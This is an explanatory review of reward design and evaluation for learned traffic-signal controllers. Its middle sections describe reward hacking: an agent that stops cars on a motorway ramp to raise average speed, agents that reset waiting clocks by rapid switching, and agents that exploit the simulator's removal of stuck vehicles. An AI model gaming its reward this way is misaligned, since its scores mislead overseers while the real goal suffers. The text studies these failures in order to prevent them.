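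The theorem also assumes that each turn has its own queue, that cars join the next queue as soon as they leave the last one, and that roads have unlimited room, which rules out spillback. *Capacity-aware back-pressure traffic signal control* (Gregoire, Qian and colleagues, 2013) shows how the controller can fail when roads fill up. Suppose 60 cars on a wide road are waiting to enter a narrow road that is full with 40. The pressure is 20, so the movement gets green, but no car can move. Another movement has 5 cars waiting and 8 on an exit road with plenty of room. Its pressure is negative, so it stays on red. Neither queue shrinks, and the controller can keep making the same choice. In the worst case, the congestion spreads until the roads are deadlocked.

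Gregoire and colleagues rescale pressure so that every empty road has a pressure of 0 and every full road a pressure of 1. A movement into a full road then never has positive pressure. They compared this version with the original in SUMO, using morning traffic for simulated cities of four sizes. With 10,000 or 27,000 inhabitants, the two versions performed similarly. With 33,000 or 39,000, the rescaled version did better, because the original kept giving a green light to a left turn into a full street. They acknowledge that at still higher demand, congestion will spread under either version.

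Later researchers used the version that weights vehicles by position to prove a similar guarantee for roads of limited length inside the network. Their proof still allows unlimited queues on the roads leading into the network, which in a city are streets with junctions of their own.

### Turning the rule into a reward

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *PressLight*, used pressure to reward a learning agent. They measure the pressure of a movement as a difference in density,

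w = x/x_max − y/y_max

where x and y are the numbers of vehicles on the entering and exit lanes and x_max and y_max are the most those lanes can hold. The reward is minus the sum of the absolute pressures:

R = −(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The agent observes the current phase and the number of vehicles on each exit lane and on each third of every entering lane. Max pressure chooses the phase that looks best at the moment, whereas the agent can learn to choose a phase that is worse at the moment if it leads to a better sequence overall.

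The absolute values matter more than they may appear to. Return to the two movements, assume that all lanes have the same capacity, and let five cars through on one movement or the other. If nobody else arrives or leaves, the rewards, counted in vehicles, are:

| Reward | After serving the first movement | After serving the second |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the entering queues | −15 | −15 |
| Minus (entering vehicles − exit vehicles) | 0 | 0 |
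| Minus the sum of absolute pressures | −16 | −4 |

Without absolute values, the pressure reward is the same whether the cars go to a crowded road or an empty one. It can later favour the crowded road, because each car still stuck on an exit road keeps adding 1 to the reward. A designer who reuses a "pressure" reward from a paper therefore needs to check how it handles signs.

The version with absolute values measures imbalance, so it gives its best score of zero both when all roads are empty and when all are 90 per cent full.

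Wei and colleagues argue that their reward inherits the max-pressure guarantee, even when roads have limited room. Al Asif and colleagues disagree that a pressure reward is enough, because a trained agent doesn't have to choose the phase with the highest pressure, so the guarantee does not carry over automatically. They suggest that further research could either let an agent choose the phases within constraints that keep the queues stable, or keep the max-pressure rule and learn only some of its settings, such as how large an advantage another phase needs before the signal changes. In one simulation, learning these settings reduced total delay by about 44 per cent compared with position-weighted max pressure, though nobody has proved that the tuned controller keeps the guarantee either.

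*Toward A Thousand Lights* extended pressure-based agents to a network with more than a thousand signals, giving each agent its own reward. However, pressure has not displaced simpler rewards. *Expression might be enough* (2021) lists several learned controllers for networks, and the one it calls state of the art used queue length as its reward.

### Eleven rewards in Ingolstadt

Koohy and colleagues tested whether rewards that work at one junction also work when several agents learn side by side. They used a SUMO model of Ingolstadt, Germany, with traffic calibrated to the real city. Each junction had its own agent, which could choose any phase. The agent observed the number of vehicles at its junction, their speeds, the queues and the waiting times. All agents used the same learning method.

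They compared eleven rewards, some from earlier papers and some of their own, against an implementation of MOVA, and repeated each experiment 20 times. They then raised demand by giving every car a 50 per cent chance of being duplicated. The table shows the average waiting time per vehicle in seconds.

| Reward or controller | Normal demand | Demand × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total wait divided by longest wait | 28.8 | 174.4 |
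| Total wait | 33.6 | 185.5 |
| Longest wait × queue length | 40.9 | 117.6 |
| Longest wait | 45.4 | 182.4 |
| Longest wait, own and neighbouring junctions | 50.5 | 337.1 |
| Queue length, squared | 63.2 | 328.8 |
| Queue length | 66.6 | 320.4 |
| MOVA (no learning) | 163.0 | 219.6 |
| Pressure | 274.8 | 652.3 |
| Pressure, squared | 582.6 | 891.5 |
| Average speed | 1,282.1 | 1,380.3 |
| Average speed divided by highest speed | 1,359.7 | 1,392.8 |

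At normal demand, seven rewards beat MOVA, while the pressure and speed rewards did not. The average speed reward, which had done very well at the single junction in Manchester, left drivers waiting for more than 20 minutes. Koohy and colleagues decline to rank the seven successful rewards at this demand. The median run for each of the four best had a wait of 20 to 22 seconds, so their averages differ mainly because a few runs went badly.

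At the higher demand, only four rewards had a lower average wait than MOVA, and all four were based on waiting time. The lead is convincing only for the longest wait multiplied by queue length, which beat MOVA by 102 seconds with a standard error of about 22. The other three beat it by 34 to 45 seconds, with standard errors of about 35. Under the total-wait reward, the median run had an average wait of 119 seconds, far lower than MOVA's, but a quarter of runs exceeded 270 seconds, whereas MOVA's results hardly varied.

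SUMO leaves unfinished trips out of these averages, so the worst rewards may have performed even worse than the table shows.

Koohy and colleagues' explanation is that agents change the traffic their neighbours receive. Suppose an upstream agent releases ten cars every minute, and the next agent learns to have its green ready for them. If the upstream agent switches to five cars every half minute, the downstream agent's estimates become out of date, although nothing at its own junction has changed. Such an environment is called non-stationary. Koohy and colleagues suggest that agents rewarded for speed had difficulty separating the effects of their own decisions on the reward from those of the signal upstream. They believe that waiting-time rewards make the flow between junctions more predictable, and that including the longest wait stops an agent from always favouring the busiest direction.

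This is plausible, but they report only waiting times and trip durations, not how steady the flows between junctions were. Training one agent at a time while its neighbours ran fixed timings would test it more directly. They suggest another cause for the pressure results, which is that Ingolstadt's streets are less regular than the grids and main roads where pressure had succeeded before. The formula may also be at fault. As printed, it has no absolute value and puts a minus sign in front of both upstream and downstream traffic, so it's unclear which version of pressure the program used. The results are therefore a reason for caution about using that reward in that network, but they don't settle whether pressure works in general.

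### Local, neighbourhood and shared rewards

A local reward covers only the agent's own junction, a neighbourhood reward adds the junctions next to it, and a shared reward gives every agent the same score for the whole network.

Local improvement can differ greatly from network improvement. Al Asif and colleagues review a simulation of a 33-junction network in which installing delay-based max pressure at every junction reduced total travel time by 8.2 per cent compared with fixed timings. Installing it at eight well-chosen junctions reduced travel time by 10.4 per cent, and at 20 junctions by 11.4 per cent. The best locations weren't necessarily those with the longest delays or queues.

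A shared reward counts the harm that one junction does to another, but it makes it hard for an agent to tell what its own decisions achieved, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Suppose a good decision shortens the local queue by three cars, and every junction's queue also varies at random with a standard deviation of four. With a local reward, the effect is three quarters the size of the noise. With a reward that adds up 50 junctions, the noise has a standard deviation of about 28 (if the queues vary independently), so the effect is only about a tenth the size of the noise. The agent then needs about 50 times as many decisions to measure the effect equally well.

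A single agent could control every signal and receive the shared reward, but ten junctions with four phases each have more than a million combinations of phases. To keep this manageable, some methods that Wei and colleagues survey estimate the value of a combination by adding estimates for pairs of neighbouring junctions.

Neighbourhood rewards are a compromise, but the Ingolstadt experiment shows that they can lengthen waits. Adding the neighbours' longest wait to the agent's own made little difference at normal demand, but raised the average wait from 182 to 337 seconds at the higher demand. The agent observed only its own junction, so part of its reward depended on traffic it couldn't observe. The longest wait is also a poor choice for this purpose because a single driver two streets away can determine it.

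Agents can share information without sharing reward. In *CoLight*, by Wei, Xu and colleagues (2019), agents use information about neighbouring junctions to cooperate. An agent that observes a group of cars approaching can prepare a green light for them. But if its reward covers only its own queue, it receives no direct reward for holding cars back to help a neighbouring junction.

Holding cars back can sometimes improve traffic across a network. Once the number of vehicles in a city centre passes a critical level, queues block one another and the streets carry less traffic in total. Signals at the edge can prevent this by letting fewer vehicles in, a method called perimeter control, but a local queue reward penalises an agent at the edge for doing so. Al Asif and colleagues describe a version of max pressure that subtracts a penalty from the pressure of inbound movements while the centre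 is too full. A designer could add a similar term to the rewards of agents at the edge junctions only, which would keep the other agents' rewards local and easy to learn from.

### When drivers respond

Max-pressure theory assumes that a fixed share of drivers makes each turn, whatever the signals do. Real drivers change their routes when another road becomes faster. Gregoire and colleagues point out that this feedback could make queues more or less stable. *Blue Phase* (2018) also keeps routes fixed, and notes that using max pressure to guide route choice does not guarantee efficient travel times.

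In an invented example, 2,000 drivers an hour choose between a main road and a back street. The main road takes 10 + A/100 minutes when A drivers use it, and the back street takes 20 + B/100 minutes when B drivers use it. Drivers switch routes until both take the same time. New signals then shorten the main road journey by 4 minutes at any level of traffic.

| Situation | Main road (drivers an hour) | Back street (drivers an hour) | Average journey (minutes) |
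|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,500 | 500 | 25.0 |
| New signals, nobody responds | 1,500 | 500 | 22.0 |
| Drivers change route | 1,700 | 300 | 23.0 |
| Drivers change route and make new trips | 1,767 | 367 | 23.7 |

A simulation with fixed routes would show a saving of 3 minutes per driver. Rerouting reduces the saving to 2 minutes, though residents of the back street get less traffic. If the city retimed the back street's signals instead, drivers would move onto it.

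The last row adds induced traffic, the trips that people make only because driving has become quicker. If each minute saved leads to 100 extra trips an hour, the saving falls to 1.3 minutes. The additional drivers benefit too, since they now make trips they previously considered too slow. But if the city wanted shorter journeys, it gets less than half the saving found in the fixed-demand simulation.

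## How an agent can score well while traffic gets worse

Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises its reward through behaviour that harms the goal behind the reward. It differs from two more ordinary failures, a weak reward and a failure to learn. A weak reward brings a smaller benefit than a better one would, as when a queue reward leaves out the time drivers lose in braking. An agent that fails to learn does badly on both its reward and the goal, so its training record shows a problem, whereas the training record of an agent that hacks its reward looks good.

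*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes the idea precise by comparing the trained agent with a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that people already accept. In its definition, the proxy and the goal must be positively correlated under the base policy, and the agent trained on the proxy must do worse on the goal than the base policy did. The first condition rules out rewards that never made sense, such as one that penalises short journeys.

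For a signal agent, the natural base policy is the existing controller. An agent is reward hacking if it earns a high reward while delays are longer than they were under that controller. If it cuts average delay by 5 per cent when a better reward would have led to a 15 per cent cut, its reward is merely weak. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) objects to the term "reward hacking" because it unfairly places the blame on the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed reward.

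### The car that stops on the ramp

In the best-documented traffic case, the agent drives cars rather than controlling signals. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used a simulator built on SUMO to model cars joining a motorway from a ramp. Most cars followed a standard model of human driving, and the agent set the acceleration of the rest. It observed the positions and speeds of the cars it controlled and of those just ahead and behind. The goal was short journeys with little acceleration, but the agent was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars.

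Agents with small neural networks merged onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their car on the ramp and left it there. Motorway traffic no longer had to make room, so average speed rose. Average journey time also rose, because the people on the ramp never reached their destinations.

An agent rewarded for average speed can score higher by stopping the cars on a ramp, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and two are on the ramp, which has no room for more. If the ramp cars merge at 20 metres per second and the motorway cars slow from 30 to 27, the average speed is 26.4. If the ramp cars stand still and the motorway cars keep to 30, the average is 27.3. Neither average includes drivers who arrive after the ramp is full.

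The change from merging to stopping was abrupt. Once the neural network grew past a certain size, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward fell sharply. Pan and colleagues' example of an agent that behaved acceptably had a single hidden layer of only four units. A designer therefore can't assume that a reward is safe because a small trial agent behaved well with it.

A flawed reward does not always make traffic worse. Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy rewards across traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and a video game, and the true reward fell in five of the nine tests. In one traffic test, giving too little weight to harsh acceleration did no harm.

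Laidlaw and colleagues repeated the ramp experiment with five training runs. Their true reward was minus the average journey time, and their base policy imitated the model of human driving. Training on average speed made the true reward about 25 times worse than the base policy's.

A signal agent rewarded for average speed could do much the same thing with a red light. In the Ingolstadt experiment, agents trained on speed rewards left drivers waiting more than 20 minutes. Koohy and colleagues do not report how well those agents scored on their own reward, so the agents may have hacked it or may have failed to learn.

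### A waiting clock that resets

SUMO's ordinary waiting-time counter resets to zero whenever a car moves, so an agent can lower the recorded waiting time by making a queue creep forward. Suppose two single-lane roads cross and more traffic arrives than the junction can serve. Each approach has room for 20 cars inside the simulated map and is always full. Later arrivals wait outside the map, where the program does not count them. A queue discharges one car every two seconds, each phase change loses 5 seconds, and the reward is the negative sum of each car's counter.

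One controller gives each road 55 seconds of green. Cars that stop when the light changes stand for 65 seconds and leave on the next green. Another gives each road only 5 seconds. Two or three cars get through on each green, and the cars behind them move up and stop again, so no car stands for more than 15 seconds at a stretch.

| | Long greens | Rapid switching |
|---|---|---|
| Green for each road (s) | 55 | 5 |
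| Full cycle (s) | 120 | 20 |
| Highest clock reading (s) | 65 | 15 |
| Average total of the 40 clocks (vehicle-seconds) | 704 | 225 |
| Vehicles served per hour | 1,650 | 900 |
| Average time on the approach (s) | 87 | 160 |

The fourth row is the sum of the clocks' average readings. A clock that climbs from 0 to 65 once every 120 seconds averages 65²/(2 × 120), or 17.6, so 40 such clocks total 704. The last row comes from Little's law. Rapid switching reduces the penalty by two thirds, but the junction serves just over half as many vehicles and each driver takes nearly twice as long to get through.

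The example depends on the program not counting cars outside the map. If it did count them, their growing number would eventually outweigh the short clock readings. A minimum green of 15 seconds would limit the damage but not remove the incentive, since the clocks would then reach only 25 seconds, far below 65. Rewarding the change in the total doesn't help, because that ranks controllers in almost the same way.

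The closest observed case is Kristensen's agent, which appeared to flicker the green light to reset its delay timer, though the evidence comes from a single student project.

The fix is to use a measure that does not reset when a car creeps forward. *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* counts all the time a vehicle has waited since it entered the approach. In the example, a car's total would be 120 seconds when it leaves under rapid switching and 65 under long greens, so the better controller would get the better score. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) penalises SUMO's time loss instead of waiting time, because time loss keeps rising while a car crawls.

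### Vehicles that the simulator removes

An agent can also score well by exploiting SUMO's removal of stuck vehicles. Suppose SUMO removes a vehicle after it has stood still for 300 seconds, and one car is waiting on a side road. Letting it out would stop 30 main-road cars for 12 seconds each. Under a queue reward, that adds 360 vehicle-seconds to the penalty, while leaving the car until SUMO removes it adds only 300. Without removal, the car's own total would pass 360 after six minutes, and an agent that looked far enough ahead would let it out. If the program also counts removed vehicles as throughput, the agent gains reward when the car disappears.

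This failure is possible, but there seems to be no published case of a signal agent learning it. Agents in other settings have exploited simulators in similar ways. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in an aeroplane game for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, so they survived without flying anywhere.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems. It separates cases where the reward was flawed from cases where the program broke a constraint its designers had taken for granted. Vehicle removal is closer to the second kind, since vehicles do not vanish from real streets. Rewriting the reward formula is therefore less useful than changing the simulation or how it counts removed vehicles. A designer can turn removal off, or keep penalising the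 agent for each removed vehicle as though it were still waiting.

The lack of published cases is weak evidence that these failures are rare. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* found no blatant loopholes in published rewards for self-driving cars, and suggested that designers had already removed them by trial and error. Signal researchers may likewise have fixed many such failures without writing about them.

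### Queues beyond the detector

Suppose 40 cars are standing on a side road and a camera can see only the first 13. A green there releases one car every two seconds, but the camera's count stays at 13 for the first 27 departures because hidden cars move up to replace those that leave. The agent gets no benefit on that road for 54 seconds, while the visible queue on the main road grows. With a decision every five seconds and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward that far away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The agent may therefore leave the long queue waiting and serve roads where its decisions change the count.

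Muresan's agent that could detect only two queued vehicles per lane sometimes ignored long queues. This may be an observed case of an agent scoring well while traffic gets worse, but the detection limit may have harmed the agent's learning as well as its incentives.

The ramp simulation tests the same kind of flaw more cleanly. In one version, Pan and colleagues rewarded speed only near where the ramp joins the motorway. Agents with larger networks again earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true one. Pan and colleagues compare this to a city that monitors speeds only on its main roads and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

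### Rapid switching

Frequent switching is well documented, and short simulated phase changes encourage it, but it is not always a fault. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, trained an agent on a simulated junction in Cologne. The agent made a decision every 10 seconds and changed phase 82 per cent of the time, and the lights were yellow for a quarter of the time. Even so, the average wait was 5.3 seconds, compared with 38.9 seconds under fixed timings.

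In that simulator, each change took 3 seconds. At a junction that needed 5.2 seconds of yellow and all-red, as in FHWA's example, the same switching would use up 43 per cent of the time. The good result might not hold there, though nobody has tested this agent with the longer clearance time. Training with the real clearance times avoids the problem.

Some designers add a penalty for switching instead. *Adaptive Transit Signal Priority based on Deep Reinforcement Learning and Connected Vehicles* (2024) uses a reward based on average delay. It subtracts a large number if the agent ends a movement's green while its queue is still long, and another if a side-street queue passes a threshold. The penalties made training much faster but hardly changed the final agent, which suggests that the delay reward already discouraged both behaviours at that site.

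### False reports from vehicles

When signals rely on reports from connected vehicles, a driver can get more green time by sending false reports. In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) simulated 493 vehicles in Monaco, 30 of which could each report itself as up to ten vehicles. Those 30 learned when to exaggerate, and their average wait fell from 15.3 seconds to 1.2, while the average for the other vehicles rose from 25.3 seconds to 40.9.

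Saleh and colleagues added false vehicles to the reports from one approach to a junction in Cologne. With ten false vehicles per lane, the average wait across the junction rose from 5.3 seconds to 15.4, and with 20 it rose to 27.2. Nearly all the extra waiting fell on the other three approaches. Always reporting the largest possible queue did at least as much damage as a more sophisticated method.

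The Cologne agent acted on false reports about the traffic. This is not reward hacking, because the agent had finished learning and its reward formula was sound. If an agent kept learning from the same reports, its reward would be wrong too. A city can check the reports against an induction loop at the stop line, since more than three vehicles should leave during a long green if 20 are reported.

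### Why a good proxy stops working

Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally, because congestion lowers speeds and lengthens journeys. Laidlaw and colleagues confirmed that the two were correlated under their imitation of human drivers. But human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp and stay there, so the correlation is almost no guide to what happens when a car does. Training pushes the agent toward whatever behaviour scores highest, which can lead it into situations where a higher average speed no longer means shorter journeys.

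The correlation between a proxy reward and the true objective therefore depends on how the agent behaves as well as on the reward. Pan and colleagues calculated it for the same speed reward from complete runs of their own learning agents and found that it was negative. The same caution applies when a signal designer checks a proxy against past traffic data. Suppose average speed and travel time agree closely in records from fixed timings. If those timings never held a side road on red for ten minutes, the records cannot show whether the two measures would still agree under an agent that did.

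### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising the agent for departing from the base policy. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy, and r is the correlation between proxy and goal. The quantity χ² measures how differently the two policies divide their time among combinations of situation and action. It is the average, over the new policy's time, of

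(share of time under the new policy / share under the base policy) − 1

If the right-hand side of the inequality is positive, the goal must have improved. For example, with r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the penalty is 0.6, so a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375.

Suppose the existing controller keeps a side road on red for more than five minutes at one decision in a thousand. If an agent does this at two decisions in a thousand and otherwise behaves the same, the penalty is about 0.02. If it does this at half of all decisions, χ² is about 249 and the penalty is 9.5, which would outweigh almost any improvement in the proxy.

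The penalty covers situations as well as actions because small changes in action can accumulate. Suppose a side road needs 20 seconds of green per cycle to clear ten cars, and an agent gives it 18. Each decision looks almost normal, but with a two-minute cycle the queue grows by 30 cars an hour. To estimate the penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues run both the agent's policy and the base policy, and train a second network to tell their situations and actions apart. They then reduce the agent's reward for situations and actions that are easy to distinguish from the base policy's.

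Their results for the ramp are below. Each figure is the median of five training runs, in thousands, and higher is better.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy (imitation of human drivers) | −2.28 |
| Average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Average speed, penalty on unusual actions | −1.29 |
| Average speed, penalty on unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 |

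Staying close to the base policy prevented the failure and kept about 84 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward. However, the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one that scored best on the true reward. A signal designer could do the same in simulation by measuring travel time after each run.

Comparing policies only after training worked less well. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad ramp agents by measuring how much their choices differed from those of an acceptable agent. Given one bad agent and one acceptable agent, their three detectors identified the bad one 53 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

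Nobody appears to have tested the training penalty on a signal agent, and it would have drawbacks there. The inequality does not cover actions that the base policy never takes. A fixed-time plan uses one order of phases and one set of green times, so almost everything useful that an agent could learn lies outside it. An actuated controller is a better starting point because its greens vary, but an agent that stayed close to it would still have little chance to discover a new phase order. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some cases the inequality can never guarantee an improvement, even though a better policy exists.

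The agent would also inherit the old controller's faults. If the existing signals make pedestrians wait three minutes, long waits count as normal behaviour, and the penalty discourages the agent from shortening them. The agent is guaranteed only to do no worse than before.

A maximum red time or a better measure of waiting time reduces performance less than keeping the agent close to a trusted policy. Either is also easier to explain to a council, but the designer has to anticipate the failure it prevents. Staying close to a trusted policy also gives some protection against failures nobody anticipated, so it is most useful for an agent that will run with little supervision.

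## Testing a trained controller

An agent that hacks its reward scores very well in training, so its training scores can't serve as the test. A reviewer needs to decide in advance what would count as a failure, then freeze the agent and run it on simulated traffic that wasn't used in training. The scoring program also has to count every vehicle.

### Unfinished trips

SUMO's trip records omit cars still travelling when the simulation ends, so a controller that strands many cars can look better than one that gets them through after a long delay. Koohy and colleagues raised demand in Ingolstadt by only 50% for this reason.

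Suppose 1,000 cars are due to cross a junction. Controller A serves all of them, and each waits 60 seconds. Controller B serves 800, which wait 40 seconds each. The other 200 have each waited 600 seconds when the simulation stops, 120 of them on the approaches and 80 outside the simulated map because the approaches are full.

| Cars in the average | Average wait under A (s) | Average wait under B (s) |
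|---|---|---|
| Finished trips only | 60 | 40 |
| Finished trips and cars on the approaches | 60 | 113 |
| All 1,000 cars | 60 | 152 |

Even 152 seconds is too low, because the 200 cars have not finished waiting.

Other simulators handle these vehicles differently. Aimsun's *Calculation of Traffic Statistics*, a manual page for the commercial simulator, lists time spent in the "virtual queue" outside the network as a separate statistic. Its "exit-based" averages cover only vehicles that have left. Its "entry-based" averages for a road also include the vehicles still on it, but weight each one by the share of the road it has covered, so the cars stuck furthest back count least. If the 120 cars under controller B had each covered a tenth of their road, the entry-based average would be about 48 seconds.

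The simplest remedy is to stop adding traffic at the end of the test period and run the simulation until the last vehicle leaves, without letting the simulator remove stuck vehicles. If one approach never clears, the controller has a serious fault. Where a full run is impractical, the results should report, alongside the average, how many vehicles were still in the network and how many were still waiting to enter it.

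### Measures outside the reward

An agent rewarded on queue length will probably also do well on waiting time, so a good score on both is little more informative than a good score on one. Ault and Sharon scored learned controllers on delay, trip time, waiting time and queue length in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), which introduced the RESCO benchmark. In all but one case, any one of the four metrics was enough to identify the better controller.

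Controllers sometimes rank differently on travel time and waiting time. *A Methodology for the Development of RL-Based Adaptive Traffic Signal Controllers* (2021) reports that learned agents had shorter travel times than an actuated controller and max pressure, but much longer waiting times than either. However, a reviewer will usually learn more from other kinds of measures, such as pedestrian waits, stops per vehicle, harsh braking, emissions and phase changes per hour.

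Finding an omission in the reward before training is better than finding it afterward. Al Rafi and colleagues trained agents on ordinary rewards, then scored them on objectives that gave extra weight to efficiency, emissions, safety or fairness. The agents always did worse than an agent trained directly on the new objective. The researchers then tried three ways to adapt the agents using only a total score from each run. Two usually made the agents worse. The third helped by estimating the objective's hidden weights and retraining the agent, with the original kept as a fallback.

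Averages also need a breakdown by movement. If a junction serves 1,500 vehicles an hour and 60 drivers on one left turn each wait two minutes longer, the overall average rises by only 4.8 seconds. For every vehicle movement and pedestrian crossing, a test report should give the average wait, the wait that one person in twenty exceeds, and the longest wait. The longest wait tends to increase with the length of the test, so each controller needs the same amount of simulated time.

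### Traffic the agent has not seen

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) tests how trained agents perform when traffic demand changes. The researchers simulated an invented four-arm junction and rewarded their agents for reducing total delay. They trained one agent on a single traffic pattern and another on three. They compared the agents with vehicle-actuated signals, whose timings they optimised separately for each test pattern.

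On the pattern that both agents had seen, each cut average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the movement. On the least similar new pattern, the agent trained on one pattern delayed eastbound traffic more than the actuated signals did. The agent trained on three patterns still beat the actuated signals on most movements, but did slightly worse on two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour each. The researchers attribute this to the reward, in which such small flows carry little weight.

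Varied training therefore seems to help, though the study compares only two agents, and luck in training could explain part of the difference. The study also kept demand between 50 and 105 per cent of the junction's capacity, so it did not test long periods of oversaturation.

The new traffic has to differ enough from the training traffic to test the controller. In *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made new traffic for a simulated Manhattan network by shifting each vehicle's departure by up to a minute. Average travel time changed by less than 1 per cent for four of five learned methods, which is unsurprising because the routes and the number of vehicles stayed the same. When they moved agents from Manhattan to Los Angeles, which was possible for three of the methods, travel times were on average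 2, 21 and 52 per cent longer. A city could instead test a controller on a reversed rush hour, the crowd leaving a stadium, a closed lane, and its busiest recorded hour with 20 per cent more traffic.

RESCO shows how much an unrealistic test can mislead. Ault and Sharon first checked their versions of two leading methods on regular grids like those in the original papers. The results followed the published trends. MPLight, which uses a pressure reward, beat max pressure by 11 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in the original paper. They then ran the methods on SUMO models of Cologne and Ingolstadt with traffic calibrated to the real cities. The table gives average delay in seconds for three of the six tasks.

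| Method | Cologne, main road | Cologne, district | Ingolstadt, district |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDQN: a separate agent at each junction | 24.0 | 22.1 | 59.6 |
| IPPO: the same, with a different learning algorithm | 22.1 | 21.5 | 67.7 |
| MPLight: one network shared by all junctions | 83.7 | 60.4 | 78.2 |
| FMA2C: junction agents under regional managers | 25.4 | 33.3 | 90.4 |

FMA2C had beaten IDQN by 44 per cent on the grid meant to suit FMA2C, but the simpler separate agents did better on the realistic networks. Ault and Sharon suspect that MPLight struggled because it applies the same network to junctions with very different layouts. They did not tune the methods for each task, so MPLight and FMA2C might do better with more tuning, but a city would then have to repeat that work at every site.

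### Every training run

The RESCO figures above come from each method's best training episode, averaged over five training runs. In the Ingolstadt district, MPLight reached its 78-second delay at episode 64, but delay had risen above 200 seconds by the end of training. IPPO had the best figures on four of the six tasks, but its training was unstable. Over the last ten episodes, IDQN did best on every task except the Cologne district.

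A designer may reasonably keep a good version of an agent from the middle of training, but should test it again on new traffic, as with the best of ten agents. Judging the reward itself, rather than one agent trained with it, requires the results of all the runs, including the failures.

An occasional training failure can go unseen in a small number of runs. Alsaqabi found little variation over five random seeds and calls the results statistically reliable. But if one training run in ten fails badly, a set of five runs will include no failures 59 per cent of the time. *A Methodology for the Development of RL-Based Adaptive Traffic Signal Controllers* uses 30 training runs, which reduces that chance to about 4 per cent.

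### A well-tuned rival

A badly set baseline can make an agent look good. *LibSignal* (2022), which describes a software library for comparing signal controllers, includes results for two fixed-time plans at one junction. Average travel time was 702 seconds with a setting of 10 seconds and 306 seconds with a setting of 30 seconds. An agent that achieved 280 seconds would be 60 per cent better than the first plan but only 8 per cent better than the second.

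A trained controller is worth testing against both the existing signals and those signals with optimised timings. The first comparison shows what the city would gain by switching, and the second shows how much of that gain it could get by retiming alone. All the controllers should have the same minimum greens and clearance times, as they did in the 2026 robustness study.

The controllers being compared should run in the same simulator. In *LibSignal*, the same 30-second plan took 306 seconds in CityFlow, a simulator common in machine learning research, and 181 seconds in SUMO. That gap is larger than most claimed benefits of learned control. Repeating the comparison in a second simulator is a useful check, because an agent that relies on a quirk of the first will probably lose its advantage.

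### Rules that a reviewer can read

All these tests treat the agent as a black box, and they can only find faults in situations that someone thought to simulate. Xie and colleagues partly address this by replacing the trained neural network with a short formula that scores each phase. They record which phase the network chooses in each situation, and a language model proposes formulas that might reproduce those choices. A check rejects any formula that breaks basic traffic principles, for example by lowering a phase's score when more vehicles are waiting for it. The program then adds a fixed bonus or penalty to each phase's score to match the network more closely. It keeps the formulas that agree closely with the network and give short travel times.

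At one junction in Hangzhou, the resulting formula scores each phase using the total pressure of its movements, the highest pressure in any one direction, a small bonus if the phase is already green, and the fixed adjustment. It chose the same phase as the network 93 per cent of the time. Average travel time was 84.0 seconds with the formula, 86.0 with the network and 104.0 with max pressure.

The formula's fixed adjustments for the four phases are 0.42, 0.42, 0.24 and −0.34, so the last phase starts 0.76 points behind the first two and needs more pressure to be selected. The formula also has no term for time spent waiting, so a lone driver who needs the last phase could wait for as long as the other roads stay busy. A reviewer can test this by simulating one car on that movement, and can add a maximum red time if the car waits too long. It would be very hard to find the same weakness by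 inspecting a neural network's weights.

However, the formula is a different controller from the network and may have different faults. Across the methods that Xie and colleagues imitated, average agreement ranged from 40 to 84 per cent. Even with 84 per cent agreement, one set of formulas produced travel times that were 18 per cent longer on average, because small errors about when to switch accumulated. To benefit fully from a readable rule, a city should install the rule itself and test it as a new controller.

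### From the simulator to the street

*Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control Optimization* (Meess, Gerner and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons why learned control had stayed in simulation: cities lack sufficiently detailed live data, the agents are incompatible with real signal controllers, and nobody can guarantee how the agents will behave.

Al Rafi and colleagues tested the effect of poor data by training agents in one simulation and running them in another with faulty sensors. They added random errors to the vehicle counts, switched off detectors, or limited detection to between 10 and 100 metres from the stop line. Short detection ranges typically did the most harm and dead detectors the least. But for one of the two types of agent, even the best correction for dead detectors tended to make traffic worse than leaving the data uncorrected. A city should therefore test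 any correction as carefully as it tests the effects of the fault.

Late commands reduced performance more than any sensor fault did. When commands took 20 to 60 seconds to reach the lights, agents recovered most of the lost performance by predicting the traffic at the moment each command would take effect. Training with the same delay but without prediction helped much less.

A city can then run the agent alongside the old controller, which still controls the lights. The agent receives live sensor readings, and a program logs the phases it would choose. Engineers can see how often the agent requests a forbidden change and how it reacts when a camera fails. They cannot measure its effect on delay this way, because the traffic responds only to the old controller. For example, a queue that the agent would have cleared at 8:05 is still there at 8:06, so the agent makes its next choice in a situation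 it would not have created.

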